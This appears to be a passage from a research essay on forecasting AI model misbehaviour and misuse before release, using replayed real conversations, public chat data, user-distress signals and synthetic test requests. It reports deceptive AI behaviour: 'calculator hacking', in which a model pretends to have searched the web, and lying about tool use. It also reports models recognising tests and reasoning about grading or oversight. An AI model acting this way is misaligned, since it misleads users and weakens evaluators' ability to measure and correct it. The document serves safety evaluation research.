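The best-known result pools GPT-5.4 with retrospective forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. As a baseline, Williams and colleagues used OpenAI's challenging prompts, the difficult production examples in its system cards. Nine categories have such prompts, which gives 27 changes between successive models. In 13 of these, the rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92 percent), and the challenging prompts did so in seven (54 percent). Over all 27 changes, the simulation was correct in 20 and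 the challenging prompts in 16.

The simulation and the challenging prompts disagreed in five of the thirteen cases, and the simulation was right all five times, though thirteen cases is a small sample. Three of the five concerned extremism. No model failed any of the challenging prompts on extremism, so these prompts could not detect a change. A test set can therefore include a category and still miss a large increase in harm, as this one did when harmful answers about extremism rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

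The simulation was less successful at predicting exact rates. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts. For GPT-5.4, assuming that rates hadn't changed since GPT-5.2 worked about as well overall. The simulation came closer than this assumption in 11 of the 20 categories, including eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. It also beat estimates based on challenging prompts in six of nine categories. Williams and colleagues don't treat that last result as confirmatory, because they corrected an error in the baseline after seeing the outcomes.

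The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulation. They found that an unrealistic setup caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect setup, changes in what users asked would have made the forecasts wrong by a factor of at most about 2.5. That suggests the mix of broad topics changes slowly from one release to the next, although a new form of accounting fraud could spread without visibly changing a broad category.

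The search for new behaviour has had one success so far, in a retrospective test: the automated audit would have found calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, before release. This is encouraging, but the behaviour was fairly common. For GPT-5.4, the team found no new kind of misalignment occurring more than about once in 35,000 replies, assuming that the audit catches anything that appears at least ten times. The team did not look for new types of misuse.

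### Test awareness and tools in replayed conversations

Williams and colleagues compared replayed conversations with real ones and with six groups of traditional tests. All the replies came from GPT-5.2, and separate copies of the same model judged them.

| Measure | Real use | Replayed conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge classifies the conversation as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
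| Model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0–26.8% |
| Model's reasoning concerns grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76.0% |

This is strong evidence that replayed conversations look like real use, but weaker evidence about synthetic misuse requests, because the traditional tests were coding tasks, exam questions, and scenarios designed to tempt a model into scheming or cheating. The judge relied largely on obvious formatting clues, such as exam-style questions. A short chat message asking for help with an audit report has fewer clues, so a well-written misuse test may be harder to detect than any of the traditional tests.

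Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat because the result depends on files, websites and other systems that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the tools' responses. They tested this method on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees used Codex.

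A judge model then saw a real and a simulated session side by side and tried to pick the real one. It picked the simulated session 11.6 percent of the time when the imitating model had no extra information. The figure rose to 49.5 percent, almost the 50 percent expected from guessing, when the imitating model had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, examples of past tool responses, and read-only access to network services. A commenter in the forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* said that tool errors and unexpected file changes can make a model suspect it is being tested, in real use as well as in simulations.

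OpenAI has since used the approach on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, the model received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, according to OpenAI's system card. These results all come from software work by the company's own staff, who have little reason to attempt misuse. Imitating accounting systems or laboratory equipment would be a separate problem.

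### What a floor of one in 200,000 means for rare misuse

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. For misuse, this limit applies to harmful answers, which are rarer than harmful requests. If a request type makes up a share $q$ of all messages and the model helps with a share $u$ of those requests, harmful answers of that type occur at a rate of $q \times u$.

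Suppose one message in 100,000 asks for help concealing a loss from auditors, and the model helps 2 percent of the time. A harmful answer then occurs once in five million messages, which is 25 times rarer than the floor of one in 200,000. A replay of 200,000 messages would have about a 4 percent chance of containing at least one harmful answer, and a developer would need to replay about 50 million messages to expect ten.

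Many such types together can still be easy to measure. If 500 of them were equally common, they would together produce a harmful answer once in 10,000 messages, which is 20 times the floor. A simulation could then estimate the total harmful professional help without showing which professions it came from. OpenAI's category of "non-violent wrongdoing" has this problem because it covers everything from theft to tax fraud. With GPT-5.4 it occurred 11.4 times per 100,000 replies, or about 80 times in 700,000 conversations.

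A provider could lower the floor for one profession by replaying only that profession's conversations. If accounting makes up 2 percent of messages, 200,000 accounting messages are as many as a random sample of ten million would contain. The type in the example would then produce about two harmful answers. To estimate the rate over all use, the provider would weight each field's rate $r_h$ by the field's share of messages $W_h$:

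$$\hat r = \sum_h W_h\, r_h$$

Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions sample more conversations from areas where failures are likely, then correct for the imbalance. They warn that this sampling would still miss failures that arise when a model's new abilities lead people to make requests that older conversations don't contain.

### Using WildChat in place of private conversations

Outside evaluators don't have access to a provider's conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested whether evaluators could instead use WildChat, a public dataset of conversations that users agreed to share in exchange for free access. They replayed about 100,000 of these conversations with five OpenAI models, graded the replies in 19 categories, and compared the rate for each category with the rate in real use.

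Williams and colleagues report that forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 were off by an average factor of 2.44 when based on WildChat, compared with 1.75 when based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models had the lower rate of bad behaviour 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

Individual forecasts could be much further off. Across all five models, 95 percent of predictions fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. If an auditor predicted ten cases per 100,000 replies, the real figure could plausibly be from one to 110. This accuracy is enough to tell common failures from rare ones, because the rates span four orders of magnitude, but it is rarely enough to tell whether a new model is somewhat worse than the last.

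The errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely related to agents, such as lying about tools. WildChat dates from 2023 and 2024, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages. WildChat is therefore least reliable for long tasks with tools, which make up a growing part of professional work.

Sampling also raises the minimum frequency at which a behaviour can be reliably detected. By the rule of three, a sample of 100,000 conversations will reliably include a behaviour only if it occurs at least about three times in 100,000. The harmful accounting answers in the earlier example would have a 2 percent chance of appearing in the sample.

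Outsiders also can't see a model's private reasoning, but when Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error in the misalignment categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. Hiding the reasoning should matter even less for misuse, where the harm is in the answer.

In a final experiment, Sheahan and Carroll used 10,000 WildChat prompts to rank 15 models from four companies. For the 11 models that also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing alignment with synthetic conversations, the two rankings were almost identical (a correlation of 0.97). Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may measure general quality. As with the small version of SoSBench, agreement on rankings is not evidence that the two sets of prompts cover the same harms.

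### Finding unknown failures from users' reactions

Graders need to know what to look for, so developers also want ways to find failures that nobody has listed. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, January 2026) describes a search that starts from users' reactions. Reasoning models read past ChatGPT conversations and look for signs that the user's mood got worse. They then check whether something ChatGPT did wrong might explain the change, and group the problems they find by theme.

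Conversations in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. Two of them included failures that a test author might not think of. In one, ChatGPT relied on out-of-date sources and repeatedly denied that a user had felt a recent earthquake. In the other, it wrote a spreadsheet macro that deleted all of a user's data.

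User distress is a much less useful signal for misuse, because a user who gets the harmful help they wanted has no reason to be upset. In one of Sheahan's examples, ChatGPT polished a message asking another person for a gift card, which may have been a romance scam. The system flagged the conversation only because it classified the user's pleas for money as distress, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch". An accountant who gets a convincing explanation for a missing sum will probably be satisfied. A refusal is more likely to cause frustration, so a search for unhappy users may find more failed attempts at misuse than successful ones.

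Even for ordinary failures, reading only the conversations in which violations are twice as common would miss most violations. Suppose the user's mood worsens in 10 percent of conversations, and 2 percent of these contain a violation, compared with 1 percent of the rest. Reading only the conversations where mood worsens would nearly halve the number read per violation found, but would miss 82 percent of all violations.

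### Testing whether two sets of requests can be told apart

An evaluator who has both synthetic and real requests can measure how different they are with a classifier two-sample test:

1. Take equal numbers of requests from the two sets and convert them into embeddings.
2. Train a simple classifier on some of them to predict which set each came from.
3. Score the classifier on the remaining requests, and repeat with different requests held back.
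4. As a control, run the same test on two random halves of one set.

The usual measure is the AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms. It equals the probability that the classifier gives a random request from the first set a higher score than a random request from the second. An AUC of 0.5 means the classifier does no better than chance, and 1 means it separates the sets perfectly.

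Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) used this test in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* to compare safety training data with three benchmarks. The AUC was 0.964 for HEx-PHI, 0.978 for SORRY-Bench and 0.998 for AdvBench, against 0.503 for the control, so the benchmarks were very different from the training data. This is useful for checking that a test measures more than memorised refusals. The comparison did not include real traffic, so it doesn't show whether the benchmarks resemble it.

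Kumar and colleagues also sorted the prompts by topic. Topics that each made up less than 5 percent of the training data accounted for 39 percent of the benchmark prompts. After standard safety training, three small open models gave harmful answers to 29.7 percent of the prompts on these topics and 16.5 percent of the other prompts. For unqualified professional advice, which made up 1.3 percent of the training data, the rate was 42.3 percent. Some topics may simply be harder, but the pattern suggests that topics with little training data need more tests.

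A high AUC can reflect differences in style rather than topic. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a simple classifier using a language model's internal features identified which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6 percent accuracy. Each dataset evidently has its own recognisable style. A classifier could therefore separate synthetic tests from real misuse with an AUC near 1 even if the tests contained every request type.

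A low AUC can also hide missing types. Suppose a test set matches real misuse perfectly except that it lacks types that make up a share $\varepsilon$ of real requests. The best possible classifier recognises all the requests of the missing types and guesses on the rest, so

$$\text{AUC} = \varepsilon \times 1 + (1-\varepsilon) \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}$$

If the missing types make up 12 percent of misuse, the AUC is only 0.56. Hundreds of rare types could together make up just 2 percent, and the AUC would then be 0.51, which would be hard to distinguish from the control, whose standard deviation was 0.014.

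An evaluator could separate topics from wording by running the test first on category labels alone, then on the text of requests within a single category. If the two sets can be told apart by their text but not by their labels, the difference is in the wording.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *ToxicChat*, tested whether detectors built for other text worked on harmful prompts from real users. They collected 10,166 prompts that people had sent to a public demonstration of the chatbot Vicuna and labelled 7.1 percent of them as toxic. OpenAI's moderation filter of the time caught 11.7 percent of the toxic prompts, and Perspective, a filter for online comments, caught 2.7 percent. A small model had an F1 score of 72.1 percent when trained on part of the new data, compared with 42.7 percent when trained on six older datasets combined.

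*ToxicChat* is evidence that real prompts can differ enough from earlier data to make a detector almost useless. But four researchers, not accountants or engineers, labelled its data, and the labels cover offensive content and attempts to provoke it. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real adversarial traffic, the natural starting point for a similar study of professional misuse.

### Why synthetic requests are still needed

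A developer needs to know whether a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon before any user asks it to, but past conversations may contain no such request. OpenAI considers traditional tests better than Deployment Simulation for rare but severe harms, and uses both methods.

Synthetic requests are also far more efficient for measuring how a model handles a rare type of misuse. If one message in 100,000 asks for help concealing a loss, a developer would have to replay about 100 million messages to test 1,000 such requests. An accountant working with a language model could write 1,000 in much less time. If the model being tested helped with 20 of them, its estimated unsafe rate for that type would be about 2 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 1 to 3 percent.

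Real records can then be used to measure how often such requests occur. Multiplying the 2 percent rate of harmful answers by the frequency of these requests, one in 100,000 messages, gives an estimate of one harmful answer in five million messages, which neither method could easily produce alone.

The estimate depends on the synthetic requests being realistic, and even a few real examples can help check this. Suppose experts find ten real requests to conceal a loss, and the model helps with two of them. If its true unsafe rate on real requests were 2 percent, it would help with two or more out of ten less than 2 percent of the time. The evaluator should then suspect that the synthetic requests are too easy to refuse, and rewrite them using the real ones as a guide.

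Evaluators can also add synthetic requests to real conversations. For example, with the user's permission, they could take a harmless conversation about preparing accounts and add a harmful request at the end. The test would keep the context and vocabulary of ordinary work and show fewer signs of being a test, and the evaluator could still choose which type of misuse to cover.
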